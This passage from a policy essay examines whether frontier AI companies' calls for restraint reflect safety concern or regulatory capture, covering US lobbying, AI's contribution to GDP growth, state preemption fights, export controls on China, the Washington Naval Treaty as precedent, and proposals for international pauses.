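The economics of this argument is sound. If audits cost $30 million a year, they would take 0.1% of revenue from a company with $30 billion in sales and 60% from a start-up with $50 million. But SB 53's main duties and Amodei's plan both exempt small developers, so neither this start-up nor a business that adapted a small model to its own needs would pay anything. Sacks's objection would apply if a law had no such exemptions or if a later legislature narrowed them. Safety campaigners, who have long warned about small models that anyone can download and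 modify, could press for narrower exemptions.

An exemption for small firms does not disprove capture, though. Stigler expected regulation to be lenient toward small firms, because they have votes and politicians sympathize with them. Under the oil import quotas of 1959, the smallest refineries could import 11.4% of the oil they used, while the largest could import only 3.8%. Anthropic has most reason to fear competition from a well-funded company approaching the frontier, and a compute threshold would end that company's exemption just as it became a serious rival.

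Such a law could help or hurt that challenger, depending on which part of it matters most. Long licence reviews would help established companies, which could keep selling approved models while the challenger waited. A ceiling on capability would help the challenger, because the leader would reach it first and have to stop while others caught up. Amodei has asked for both. Sacks therefore has a stronger case when he attacks the burden of approval than when he calls the whole plan regulatory capture.

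In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) criticizes Amodei's September plan. He believes Amodei's concern is genuine but comes second to his commercial ambitions, since Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock-market listing. He also says Amodei wants the government to require testing and auditing that Anthropic already does. Such a rule would raise other companies' costs more than Anthropic's.

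Karpf finds the plan self-serving and also too weak, because its evaluators would lack the legal powers of bank supervisors. They would work beside people earning several times their salary and might soon apply for the same jobs. He compares them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed. In his November essay, Amodei answers part of this criticism by asking for evaluators and blocking powers in law, but his proposal doesn't remove the temptation of a better-paid job.

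Criticism of this kind doesn't rule out capture, though people sometimes treat it as a defence against that charge. A plan can be both oppressive and feeble if it is expensive for newcomers and easy for established companies, which is roughly what the airlines had.

### What would reveal a company's motives?

Companies that wanted protection and companies that feared a disaster could sign the same public letter. They would be more likely to disagree about the details of a law and what to do before it passed.

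| | Self-interest would favour | Concern about safety would favour | Anthropic in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| State laws | A federal law that overrides them | Freedom for states to be stricter | Overrode several kinds of state rule in its October draft; Amodei opposed this in November |
| New duties | Practices it already follows | Duties that would slow it down | Both: outside evaluators, and a wait of 60–90 days where its own rule is 14 |
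| Power to block models | Narrow grounds | Broad grounds, covering training | Narrow in October, broad in November |
| Conduct without a law | No costly delays | Some costly delays | Dropped its pledge to pause in February; delayed its next model in November |

The record is mixed, and some of these choices have innocent explanations. Someone who sincerely feared AI might still prefer one federal law to fifty state laws, or want a judge to check officials' power over companies. A delay is better evidence of concern than an essay because it costs money, but the cost of a six-week delay is modest for a company that wants regulators to trust it.

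Anthropic's lobbying would provide better evidence. If its lobbyists replaced the October draft with a bill that followed Amodei's November essay, and kept supporting it after opponents removed the override of state laws, self-interest would be a less convincing explanation. If they gave up the waiting period and the blocking powers to save the override, Sacks would have a strong case. Private letters and internal documents would also help, since historians have learned much about the railroads' intentions from what executives wrote to one another.

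Researchers could also repeat the share-price tests now that Anthropic is a listed company. A rise in its share price in response to a law would be hard to interpret, because the law could have raised it by keeping competitors out, by ending a costly race or by making a catastrophe less likely. Data from after the law took effect would better distinguish these explanations. If the law mainly kept competitors out, fewer new companies would reach the frontier and customers would pay more for models of a given quality, much as electricity customers did in the early-regulating states Jarrell studied.

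This evidence may not reveal a single motive, because the same rule can serve two. In the simple three-company contest, a cap on spending doubled every company's profit without excluding anyone. If the contest were also dangerous, the cap would make everyone safer. An executive who worried about both his shareholders and the public would have two good reasons to ask for it, and might not know which mattered more to him.

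Legislators can vote without settling that question. They can keep the provisions that reduce the danger, remove those that only protect established companies (such as free compute permits based on past use), and see whether the companies still support the bill.

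## Who supports and who opposes restraint in the United States?

A law that cut AI spending would cost a few companies and their investors a great deal, while its benefits would reach almost everyone in small amounts. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson explained why small groups with large stakes usually win such disputes. A political campaign costs money, and people who contribute nothing still share in the result. If a campaign costs *C* and would gain a group *V* in total, a member who receives a fraction *F* of that gain will pay for the campaign alone only if *FV* exceeds *C*.

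Suppose a limit on AI spending would cost five companies $10 billion each and bring 340 million Americans benefits worth $100 billion in total. Any one company would gain by funding a $50 million campaign against the limit, even if the other four paid nothing. Each American would gain about $294, far too little to justify funding a campaign in its favour. The limit would probably fail, even though its benefits would be twice its costs.

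American politics in 2026 only partly fitted this pattern. Before the midterm elections of 3 November, the main group campaigning for stricter AI rules outspent the main group opposing them, partly because an AI company helped fund it. Many opponents of data centres also have a large personal stake because they live nearby.

### Companies on both sides

Anthropic and OpenAI have both asked for limits on how capable AI may become, while Meta's chief executive did not endorse a slowdown. Their leaders' political donations are harder to classify. Public First, backed by Anthropic and Amodei, spent more than $63 million on the midterms by its own count, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Leading the Future, which wants lighter federal regulation, spent at least $54 million. Its biggest donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman,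 and his wife, who together gave $25 million, according to HR NEWS's *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026).

Brockman had planned to give another $25 million but dropped the plan after OpenAI employees objected to the group's part in defeating Alex Bores, the architect of New York's AI law, in a congressional primary. Brockman had helped pay for the year's main campaign against strict AI laws, but he later co-signed OpenAI's November proposal for capability limits. He may have changed his mind, or he may prefer limits that developers set themselves, which would fit the proposal because it doesn't mention government enforcement.

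Nvidia earned 88% of its revenue from data centres in its 2025 financial year, so a cap on compute would reduce its sales. It has opposed export limits and proposals for remote shut-off switches in its chips. Anthropic and OpenAI support three bills that would track Nvidia's chips abroad, restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China, and ban sales of the more advanced Blackwell chips there for 18 months, according to The Business Times. These bills could leave more chips for American buyers, which gives the labs a commercial reason to support them as well as a security one.

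*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a November dispute over Nvidia's closeness to the White House. In its account, chief executive Jensen Huang resigned, and the board reinstated him 11 days later after President Trump lobbied it directly. Members of both parties then pushed harder for export controls, according to the roundup.

The cloud companies' interests depend on the type of limit. Amazon, Google and Microsoft could lose orders from AI labs if a law restricted research compute, but a halt to new construction would make their existing data centres scarcer and more valuable. In January 2026, Microsoft promised to cover the electricity costs of its data centres and not to seek local property-tax reductions. These promises address neighbours' complaints without limiting how much Microsoft builds.

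Developers of open models, which anyone can download and modify, have a particular objection to licensing. A regulator can order a company to switch off a model on its own servers, but nobody can recall copies that thousands of people have downloaded. Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed California's SB 1047 in 2024 partly because they feared its liability rules would discourage companies from publishing models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. The bill's sponsor, Scott Wiener, won a seat in Congress in November with Public First's help.

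It is unclear whether investors support restraint. Anthropic's shares rose more than 10% on 30 November, the day Amodei announced the delay to its next model and asked for legislation. The rise may have had other causes, since the shares had fallen the week before and Reuters reported the same day that Anthropic was planning an announcement about encryption. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors may weigh the public interest against shareholders' profits, but a low share price would still make raising money more expensive.

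### Neighbours, unions and campaigners

Opposition to data centres crosses party lines. In New Hampshire, the Republican governor, Kelly Ayotte, said in September that she would support a multi-year moratorium, after residents opposed projects in Nottingham and Bow. New Hampshire Bulletin's *Lawmakers say push from public, governor behind new batch* describes two competing drafts. Senator Daniel Innis, a Republican, wants a pause until the end of 2027, and Representative Thomas Cormen, a Democrat, wants one until the end of 2028. Innis wants better terms for his constituents rather than slower AI, and he expects to approve some data centres once the state has rules to protect electricity customers.

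Unions' positions vary with their members' work. Construction unions have often supported data-centre projects because building them creates jobs. The AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, opposed a federal ban on state AI laws in 2025 and wants workers to have a say in how employers use AI, but neither position is a call for smaller training runs.

Safety campaigners come closest to asking for restraint of frontier AI itself. Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, has called for the government to have authority to halt the deployment of models that could cause a catastrophe. The campaigners have benefited from public anger about data centres, but a developer could settle many of the complaints behind that anger without delaying any research.

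### How much does growth depend on AI spending?

Any government that restrained AI spending would also have to consider the effect on the economy. American statistics don't count AI separately, and economists disagree sharply about how much it contributes, mainly because of imports.

GDP measures what a country produces, so statisticians add up spending and subtract imports. If a company spends $10 billion on servers and $8 billion of that pays for foreign components, investment rises by $10 billion, imports rise by $8 billion, and GDP rises by $2 billion. Subtracting imports removes the foreign production included in the investment figure. It does not mean that imports shrink the economy.

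Harvard economist Jason Furman calculated that investment in information-processing equipment and software accounted for 92% of US GDP growth in the first half of 2025. Rubinton and Patro (2026) estimated in *Tracking AI's Contribution to GDP Growth*, a Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis study, that AI-related investment contributed about 39% of growth over the first nine months of that year. Jan Hatzius, chief economist of Goldman Sachs, put the contribution for 2025 at "basically zero", Gizmodo reported, because in his view most of the production that AI investment paid for took place in countries such as Taiwan and South Korea.

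Figures for 2026 vary just as much. Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), in *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, a Federal Reserve Board note, add up spending on software, data centres, power facilities and computers, then adjust for trade. They estimate that AI added 0.73 percentage points to first-quarter growth of 2.1%, according to Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026). That is after subtracting 0.45 points for net imports of computers and parts. AI therefore accounted for about 35% of growth, or 56% before subtracting imports. Both shares may be too high, because the spending total includes ordinary office computers and software.

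In the third quarter, growth reached an annual rate of 4.3%. The economist Menzie Chinn found that investment in computers and software added about as much to growth as imports of computers and semiconductors subtracted (*Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised*, Econbrowser, 2026). His calculation does not separate out the construction of data centres and power stations, which uses more domestic labour.

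| Period | Calculation | AI's share of US growth |
|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | Furman | 92% |
| First nine months of 2025 | Rubinton and Patro | 39% |
| Whole of 2025 | Hatzius | Basically zero |
| First quarter of 2026 | Soto and colleagues | 35% after imports, 56% before |
| Third quarter of 2026 | Econbrowser | Near zero for computers and software, after imports |

Sales of AI services abroad do little to offset the imports. Exports of computer services, which include foreign subscriptions to American AI, are only about $22 billion a year, according to Knightley, an economist at the bank ING.

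The calculation that subtracts imports is the better guide to how much American production would disappear if companies stopped buying chips. But it misses AI's effect on household spending through share prices. Consumer spending grew at an annual rate of 4.2% in the third quarter, led by richer households whose shares had risen in value, according to Khaleej Times' *US economy roars ahead in third quarter, inflation remains high in October* (2026). Wages can't explain that growth, since total wages, adjusted for inflation, had risen only 0.6% in a year, as The National Memo's *Third-Quarter Growth Driven By AI Bubble Still Leaves Economy Vulnerable* points out.

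AI's share of stock-market value also depends on the definition. The Bank of England reported in October 2025 that the five largest companies in the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies, made up close to 30% of its value, the highest concentration in 50 years. Those companies also sell phones, advertising and much else. JPMorgan used a broader definition, under which 30 AI-linked companies made up about 44% of the index. In November 2026 Nvidia alone lost about $1 trillion in value in the days after Huang resigned.

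### A halt now or a crash later

Chinn estimated in August that if share prices fell 7% between June and December, household wealth would end 2026 no higher than it began, after inflation. Consumption growth would be about one percentage point lower and GDP growth about two thirds of a point lower, according to Econbrowser's *“Core GDP” and AI Related Imports and Investment Contribution to GDP* (2026). The reduction in GDP growth would be almost as large as the whole contribution of AI investment in the first quarter. In October 2025, Gita Gopinath, a former chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, estimated that a much larger fall, like the crash after the dot-com boom, would destroy more than $20 trillion of American household wealth and cut growth by about two points.

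A halt could therefore do more damage by frightening investors than by cancelling orders. The damage would depend on the kind of halt. A cap on the share of compute that goes to research would let companies keep buying chips and building data centres, whereas a freeze on all construction would hit builders and suppliers at once.

Some of the lost activity would also come back elsewhere. Investment in buildings other than data centres has fallen since the start of 2025, and firms in several parts of the country have struggled to find construction workers. If data-centre construction slowed, some of its workers could build other things. Furman, who calculated the 92% figure, similarly thought that without the AI boom, lower interest rates and electricity prices would have helped other industries make up perhaps half the loss. A slowdown would also do less harm when demand is strong, and in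 late November 2026 economists expected the Federal Reserve to raise interest rates in December because inflation was too high.

Waiting is also risky, because a bigger boom would do more damage if it ended. Suppose AI investment equals 2% of GDP and half of it pays for imports. If all of it stopped, American production would fall by 1% of GDP. If investment first grew to 4% of GDP, the fall would be 2%. By then, companies would also have borrowed more and households would have come to rely on higher share prices. This favours slowing down early and gradually. But each year of growth also makes politicians more afraid of a slowdown, and a few companies control the pace of investment. The San Francisco Fed's *Is Optimism for Artificial Intelligence Boosting Investment?* (2026) found that growth in listed companies' capital spending in 2025 came entirely from the largest companies that were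 positive about AI.

On 29 October, progressive Democrats in the House introduced a resolution against any bailout if the AI boom collapses. The resolution might make lenders less confident of a bailout, but it would not limit spending.

### The White House and the midterms

President Trump has often claimed credit for trillions of dollars of technology investment, according to The National's *Will Democrats stop Trump's 'flourishing' AI and data centre policies?* (2026). On 29 September, the day he signed the White House Accord, he vowed never to "stifle" AI, the Associated Press reported. Vice-President JD Vance had said that AI companies were "begging the government to regulate them", according to TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance*. The day after the midterms, Trump reminded Congress that he could still veto its bills.

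Democrats won both chambers on 3 November. They will hold at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and 56 of the 100 Senate seats. They also took six governorships from the Republicans, bringing their total to 30.

The AI groups' money seems to have had little to do with this. Of the 48 congressional candidates Leading the Future backed, 41 won, but many were in safe seats. Ten of Public First's 17 candidates won. The two groups competed most directly in the Bores primary. Public First spent $15 million supporting Bores and Leading the Future spent $8 million opposing him, and he lost. Leading the Future also spent more than $4 million supporting Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who lost in a state Trump had won by 18 points.

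Sledge (2026) found in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that the AI groups changed tactics as voters of both parties turned against the industry. They put $50.7 million into primaries, and only 5% of their direct spending went to contested races in the general election. Individual donors spent far more. According to *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026), Elon Musk put over $445 million into the elections, including about $224 million to support Republicans in Texas, who lost nearly every statewide race there. Musk had publicly agreed with Amodei's call for pacing in September, but his donations went to many causes besides AI.

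### What do voters want?

In NBC's exit poll, two thirds of voters said AI would harm society more than it would help. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56% called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress. Hashim's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) argues that AI did not decide people's votes, except in some local races. Polls before the election also found that voters did not rank AI among their top concerns. These accounts can all be true because answers depend on how the question is worded. A voter asked directly about AI may well call it a major factor, but put prices or the war in Iran first when choosing from a list of issues.

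Gallup asked more directly about speed in spring 2025. About 80% of respondents preferred to keep rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI developed more slowly, while 9% preferred to develop AI as quickly as possible, even with fewer rules. The question did not mention jobs, share prices or what a slowdown would cost, so the result probably overstates support for a costly halt.

In November, voters approved more than 40 local measures to restrict data centres. Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026) notes that 21 of these were in Ohio and that some only changed zoning or required approval for new projects. These votes are good evidence that many people don't want a data centre nearby, but weaker evidence that they want AI to advance more slowly.

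### Can states set stricter rules?

Congress can pass laws that override state laws on the same subject, which is called preemption. The technology industry has spent more than a year trying to get first Congress and then the White House to override state AI laws.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 July 2025 | The Senate votes 99–1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill |
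| 11 December 2025 | Trump orders the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court |
| 20 March 2026 | The White House asks Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard" |
| 1 July 2026 | The FTC votes 2–0 to seek comment on a statement that federal rules already override conflicting state AI laws |
| 23 July 2026 | Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduce the FRONTIER Act, which would bar new state duties on AI developers in three areas |
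| 19 November 2026 | Trahan proposes to let stricter state laws stand |

Trahan's change would turn the federal law from a ceiling on state rules into a floor. Suppose Congress gave developers 15 days to report a serious incident and New York gave them 72 hours. With a ceiling, the 15-day limit would apply everywhere, but with a floor, a developer in New York would still have to report within 72 hours. The privacy group EPIC, which argues that neither the president nor an agency can override state laws without Congress, prefers a floor. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) notes that it is unsettled who would decide whether a state law is more protective.

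Technology companies say that differing state laws are expensive to follow. Their trade group, the CCIA, estimated that federal preemption of those laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue that the CCIA expects from faster AI adoption, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Little of the estimate therefore reflects the cost of complying with different state laws.

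Some Republicans also oppose preemption. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that an early draft of the Obernolte–Trahan bill in June would have overridden state laws for three years. At a debate on 1 December, the Utah Republican Doug Fiefia objected that "Three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026). He would leave catastrophic risks to the federal government and let states handle matters such as fraud and children's safety. The federal government would then have most of the responsibility for restraining frontier AI.

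### What Congress can still pass this year

The outgoing Congress has two AI-related measures well advanced, and neither would limit AI spending at home. One is the annual defence bill. By 1 December lawmakers were negotiating over adding several chip-export proposals to it, with support from the Republican speaker, Mike Johnson, and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries. The other bill would change federal permitting and direct the energy regulator to protect customers from the cost of supplying data centres. The Senate voted 73–25 on 9 November to advance it but still had to consider amendments and hold a final vote.

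The FRONTIER Act has not passed either chamber. Trahan is rewriting it and may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to her changes by the end of November.

Ordinary bills usually need 60 votes in the Senate, so the new Democratic majority will need four Republicans. Overriding a veto would take two thirds of each chamber, including 11 Republican senators and as many as 31 Republican representatives. Democrats also disagree about licences, liability and taxes, according to The National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?*. Leading Democrats on the tax-writing committees want to reconsider the immediate deduction for equipment, and changing it would affect capital expenditure more directly than most of the safety bills would.

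## Would restraint in one country hand the lead to another?

The most common objection to slowing AI in the United States is that China would not slow down too. If only American companies held back, an authoritarian government might end up with the most powerful AI, and the world would face much the same danger as before. The objection is right only if Chinese developers can keep up their pace without new American models to learn from, and can catch up before the slowdown ends. A Chinese lead would also have to be worse than whatever the slowdown prevents.

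### A fourth company outside the cap

In the earlier contest, three companies competed for a prize worth $900 billion. Suppose a fourth company, in another country, joins them. The home government caps spending by its own three companies at $100 billion each but has no power over the foreign company.

| $ billion, except the last column | Each home company spends | The outsider spends | Each home company nets | The outsider nets | Chance that a home company wins |
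|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 169 | 169 | 56 | 56 | 75% |
| Cap on the home companies | 100 | 220 | 73 | 161 | 58% |
| Cap on all four | 100 | 100 | 125 | 125 | 75% |

The outsider spends more when its rivals spend less, and its chance of winning rises from 25% to 42%. Each home company is still $17 billion better off, because it saves $69 billion in spending and loses only $52 billion in expected winnings. Companies could therefore profit from a purely national cap that made their country more likely to lose, so their support for one is not evidence that it serves the national interest.

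A government may care who wins for reasons beyond company profits, such as military power. The cap makes the three home companies $51 billion richer in total but lowers the chance of a home victory by 17 percentage points. If the government values a home victory at more than about $295 billion on top of the prize, the country loses more from the cap than it gains, leaving aside any safety benefit. A government that expects AI to decide the balance of power would put the value far higher.

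Some American spending also contributes to Chinese progress, which the picture of a contest leaves out. Chinese developers can train their models on the answers of American ones, a practice called distillation. They can also read published research or steal unpublished work.

The bottom row of the table gives the economic case for combining restraint at home with limits on the outsider's chips. Amodei favours roughly this combination, in which the United States coordinates with China on safety but keeps its export controls.

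### How far behind is China?

Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, and that the gap had ranged from four to 14 months. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, put the gap at several months or more in testimony to a House committee in April. Both estimates predate the American releases of September. They also compare publicly available models, and American companies reportedly withhold much stronger ones.

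The gap in compute is wider. The AI Futures Project estimated in 2025 that the United States had about five times as much as China, and that Chinese companies were spending about a quarter as much on AI chips as American ones. It still expected China to be only three to six months behind, because American chips are spread over many companies. Google had about 15% of the world's advanced compute and OpenAI 5% to 10%. If the five-to-one estimate is right, China had at most a sixth of the world total, so a single Chinese project using all of it would roughly match Google at best.

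### Would Chinese developers slow down too?

Lifland and colleagues argue that a slowdown in the United States would also slow China, since Chinese companies would have weaker models to distil and less worth stealing. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, builds this into a model of a leading country and a follower. The follower's monthly progress is

*a* + δ*G*,

where *a* is its own research, *G* is the gap between the two countries, and δ is the share of the gap it closes each month by copying. If the leader stops, the gap shrinks and there is less and less to copy. At constant research speed the follower draws level after

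ln(1 + δ*G*/*a*)/δ months.

In Gan's main case, the follower starts six months behind and needs 12 months to catch up with a leader that has stopped. Copying supplies 81% of the follower's progress at the start. A follower that copied nothing would catch up in about six months. The six-month gap and the 12-month catch-up time are the AI Futures Project's guesses, and Gan derived the 81% from them. Nobody has measured how much Chinese progress depends on American models.

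Chinese developers could plausibly manage without much copying. Chan describes how a shortage of chips has pushed them to find more efficient methods of their own, which they would still have if developers in California slowed down. Even a follower that does copy keeps closing the gap when the leader slows down without stopping.

A lead in models may also matter less than how quickly a country puts them to use. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes a Chinese strategy of accepting models a year or two behind the American ones and putting them into robots, drones and weapons sooner. If such applications decide the competition, a rule that cut research but let companies keep using chips to serve customers would do little to weaken the United States' position.

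Gan's model gives some idea of how much restraint a leading country could sustain while its rival races. The probabilities below cover a catastrophe caused by either country.

| What the leading country does | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Races | 80% |
| Puts 0.85% of compute into capability research, the least that keeps its lead | 72% |
| Puts 2.5% into capability research | 57% |
| Puts 5% into capability research and 25% into safety | 41% |
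| Pauses for 12 months and continues safety research | 29% |
| Caps the monthly risk from its own AI | 97% |
| Lets researchers use only older models | 87% |

Gan's earlier common rule, which allowed 0.06% for capability research, would let the follower overtake after about 14 months. The rule in the fourth row, which matches the AI Futures Project's proposal to reserve 70% of compute for customers and 25% for safety, does much better. The last two rules make things worse than an outright race. They slow the leader mostly near the end of the period, when models are most dangerous, and the follower catches up then with weaker safety practices. Amodei's 60-to-90-day wait is the same kind of rule as the last one.

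All these figures assume that the danger ends for both countries once either builds AI that outperforms the top human experts, for example because the winner can then protect everyone. Without that assumption, restraint achieves far less. A 24-month pause by both countries would leave the risk at 79% instead of 7%, because the follower would still have to finish the dangerous stretch.

### Four years of export controls

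The United States has limited another country's compute since October 2022, which makes its export controls on AI chips the longest-running compute limit anywhere.

| Date | American decision | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Bans sales to China of chips such as the A100 and H100 | Nvidia designs the A800 and H800 for China |
| October 2023 | Bans those too | Nvidia designs the H20 |
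| December 2024 | Restricts advanced memory and more chipmaking equipment | Chinese firms have already stockpiled memory |
| April 2025 | Requires a licence for the H20 | Sales stop |
| July 2025 | Promises the licences after all | Beijing discourages companies from buying |
| December 2025 | Agrees to allow the stronger H200, for 25% of the proceeds | Nvidia sells some under licence, then stops |
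| November 2026 | Requires licences for some chips sent to foreign data centres that serve Chinese companies | Beijing threatens countermeasures |

The first US chip export rule covered only chips that were fast both at calculating and at exchanging data with one another. Nvidia then made the H800, which exchanged data more slowly but kept most of its calculating speed. The Chinese company DeepSeek used 2,048 H800s to train V3, the model that made the company's name among researchers. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) attributes DeepSeek's rise to errors in the rule's specification. It adds that news of the December 2024 restrictions leaked in July, which gave Chinese firms time to buy enough memory for several years. Announcing a domestic cap months ahead would likewise encourage firms to stockpile before it took effect.

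Smugglers brought more AI chips into China. Grunewald and Fist, of the Center for a New American Security, estimated in 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand had entered this way the year before, with 140,000 as the middle figure. Chinese companies could also rent chips in other countries. The November rule covers shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil but exempts companies based in the United States, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. An American developer could therefore still train abroad, so a domestic compute cap would have to cover the company's computing abroad too.

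Congress is now trying to write the controls into law. In early December 2026 its leaders agreed to add the three chip bills that Anthropic and OpenAI support to the annual defence bill, which had yet to pass, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. The AI Overwatch Act contains the 18-month ban on selling Blackwell chips to China and would also restrict Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips. Blackwell chips are one generation newer than the H200. The Chip Security Act contains the tracking rule. The Match Act would press the Netherlands and Japan to adopt American limits on chipmaking equipment.

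The MATCH Act addresses what ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* describes as a major gap. American toolmakers may not service machines in China's advanced chip factories, but the Dutch firm ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron may. Negotiators softened the bill so that these companies would need American permission for such work instead of facing a ban.

### Have the controls worked?

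DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem had never been money but the bans on advanced chips. That is good evidence that the controls hurt, but it is harder to say how much of the Chinese shortage they explain, because Chan also lists weaker domestic chips and much less access to capital as causes. Chinese developers have stayed about seven months behind the frontier on average, though the gap has varied widely. The gap alone doesn't show whether the controls stopped them from catching up or made little difference.

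Anthropic believes that the United States could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months if it stopped both distillation and evasion of the controls. Anthropic competes with the companies it wants to hold back and would benefit from such a lead.

The costs are better documented. In a 2024 study from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, Crosignani and colleagues examined American companies whose Chinese customers became subject to export controls. These suppliers lost a combined total of about $130 billion in stock-market value and showed little sign of replacing those customers elsewhere.

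The controls may also strengthen Chinese chipmakers. In Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a former congressman compares them with the 1998 rules on satellite exports, which he voted for and which led foreign manufacturers to build satellites without American parts. He notes that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier. Huawei would probably have grown anyway, since Beijing wants China to make its own chips regardless of American policy. The number of chips is also a poor measure of computing power, since each is weaker than Nvidia's best.

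### Battleships

Export controls restrain a rival against its will. In 1922 five rival powers agreed to restrain themselves. After the First World War the United States, Britain and Japan were all building battleships, largely because the others were. Britain was deep in debt, and Japan was spending nearly a third of its national budget on its navy. The Washington Naval Treaty set limits on the total tonnage of battleships and battlecruisers:

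| | Limit in tons |
|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 |
| Britain | 525,000 |
| Japan | 315,000 |
| France | 175,000 |
| Italy | 175,000 |

The five countries also agreed to build almost no new battleships for ten years, and the three largest navies scrapped dozens of ships, some of them half built. American naval spending fell from about $650 million in 1921 to $333 million in 1923. Part of that drop came from ordinary demobilisation, and Congress was already reluctant to pay for the ships under construction. But any government would have found it hard to stop building while its rivals continued.

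The competition moved to cruisers. The treaty limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and eight-inch guns but set no limit on how many a navy could have, and all five navies began building cruisers of almost exactly that size. A 1927 conference in Geneva failed to agree on numbers. The London treaty of 1930 limited cruisers for the United States, Britain and Japan, and extended the halt on battleships to the end of 1936.

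Japan's navy had resented its smaller share from the start. American codebreakers read Japan's telegrams during the 1921 negotiations and learned that it would settle for six tons for every ten American tons, although it was asking for seven. In 1934 Japan demanded equality, did not get it, and gave the required two years' notice of withdrawal. In 1937 it began building the *Yamato*, nearly twice the size the treaty had allowed.

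The Washington Naval Treaty restrained battleships for about 15 years without any inspectors, because battleships took years to build in shipyards that foreigners could watch. Data centres are just as visible, but outsiders can't see what the chips inside are doing. The treaty's fixed ratios between navies are the more worrying parallel, because a mutual pause in AI would freeze the American lead, and China would have to accept second place for as long as the pause lasted.

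### Talks between Washington and Beijing

In September 2026 the US and Chinese governments agreed to hold regular talks on AI and to set up a channel for warning each other about serious incidents. The White House called the talks a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while the Chinese government called them an "AI Dialogue" (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that he also expected the two sides to compare methods of testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

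Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi wanted both countries to always keep AI under human control, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. Trump opposed global rules that might hold AI back, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The next day, Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

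Nothing announced so far would limit training, chips or spending. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA (*US, China plan AI incident channel*) that the warning channel would first require each government to make its own companies report serious incidents. So far American companies have to do this only under state law. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the September results might already be close to the most that US-China relations would allow. IFP wants American officials to go further and use the talks to prepare joint guidelines on rapid capability growth and ways of verifying them.

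### Proposals for a wider agreement

British proposals for a global pact, one of which Hassabis has endorsed, would include many countries besides the United States and China. Britain brought those two together at its Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, where both signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm, though it committed no signatory to any limit. In December 2025 more than 100 British parliamentarians backed a campaign for binding rules on the most powerful AI. Wide membership would help in practice because advanced chips, and the machines used to make them, come mostly from Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands and Japan.

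The strictest detailed proposal is a draft treaty from November 2025 by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that expects superintelligence built with current methods to cause human extinction. Under the treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, monitor those above 10^22, and prohibit research that brings superintelligence closer. Owners of more than 16 H100 chips, or the equivalent, would have to keep them in monitored facilities. At 40% of their peak speed, 16 H100s need about five years to perform 10^24 operations, so smaller collections would pose little threat under today's methods.

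Inspectors would find that threshold very demanding. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a 2025 report, considers only rules for uses of thousands of chips over several months, and suggests that hundreds of thousands of chips might be a more practical threshold. It warns that smaller uses would need more precise verification. MIRI's researchers accept that governments do not yet have the political will for such a treaty.

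### Why a pause gets harder to keep

If two countries stop capability research but keep building data centres, the gap between their best models stays the same, but a country that secretly resumes research in the second year has more chips to use. In Gan's main example, a follower that cheated from the first day would need 12 months to reach the leader's frozen level. If it waited a year before cheating, it would need 8.6 months, and if it waited two years, 5.7 months. The leader would have only that long to discover the cheating and restart its own research.

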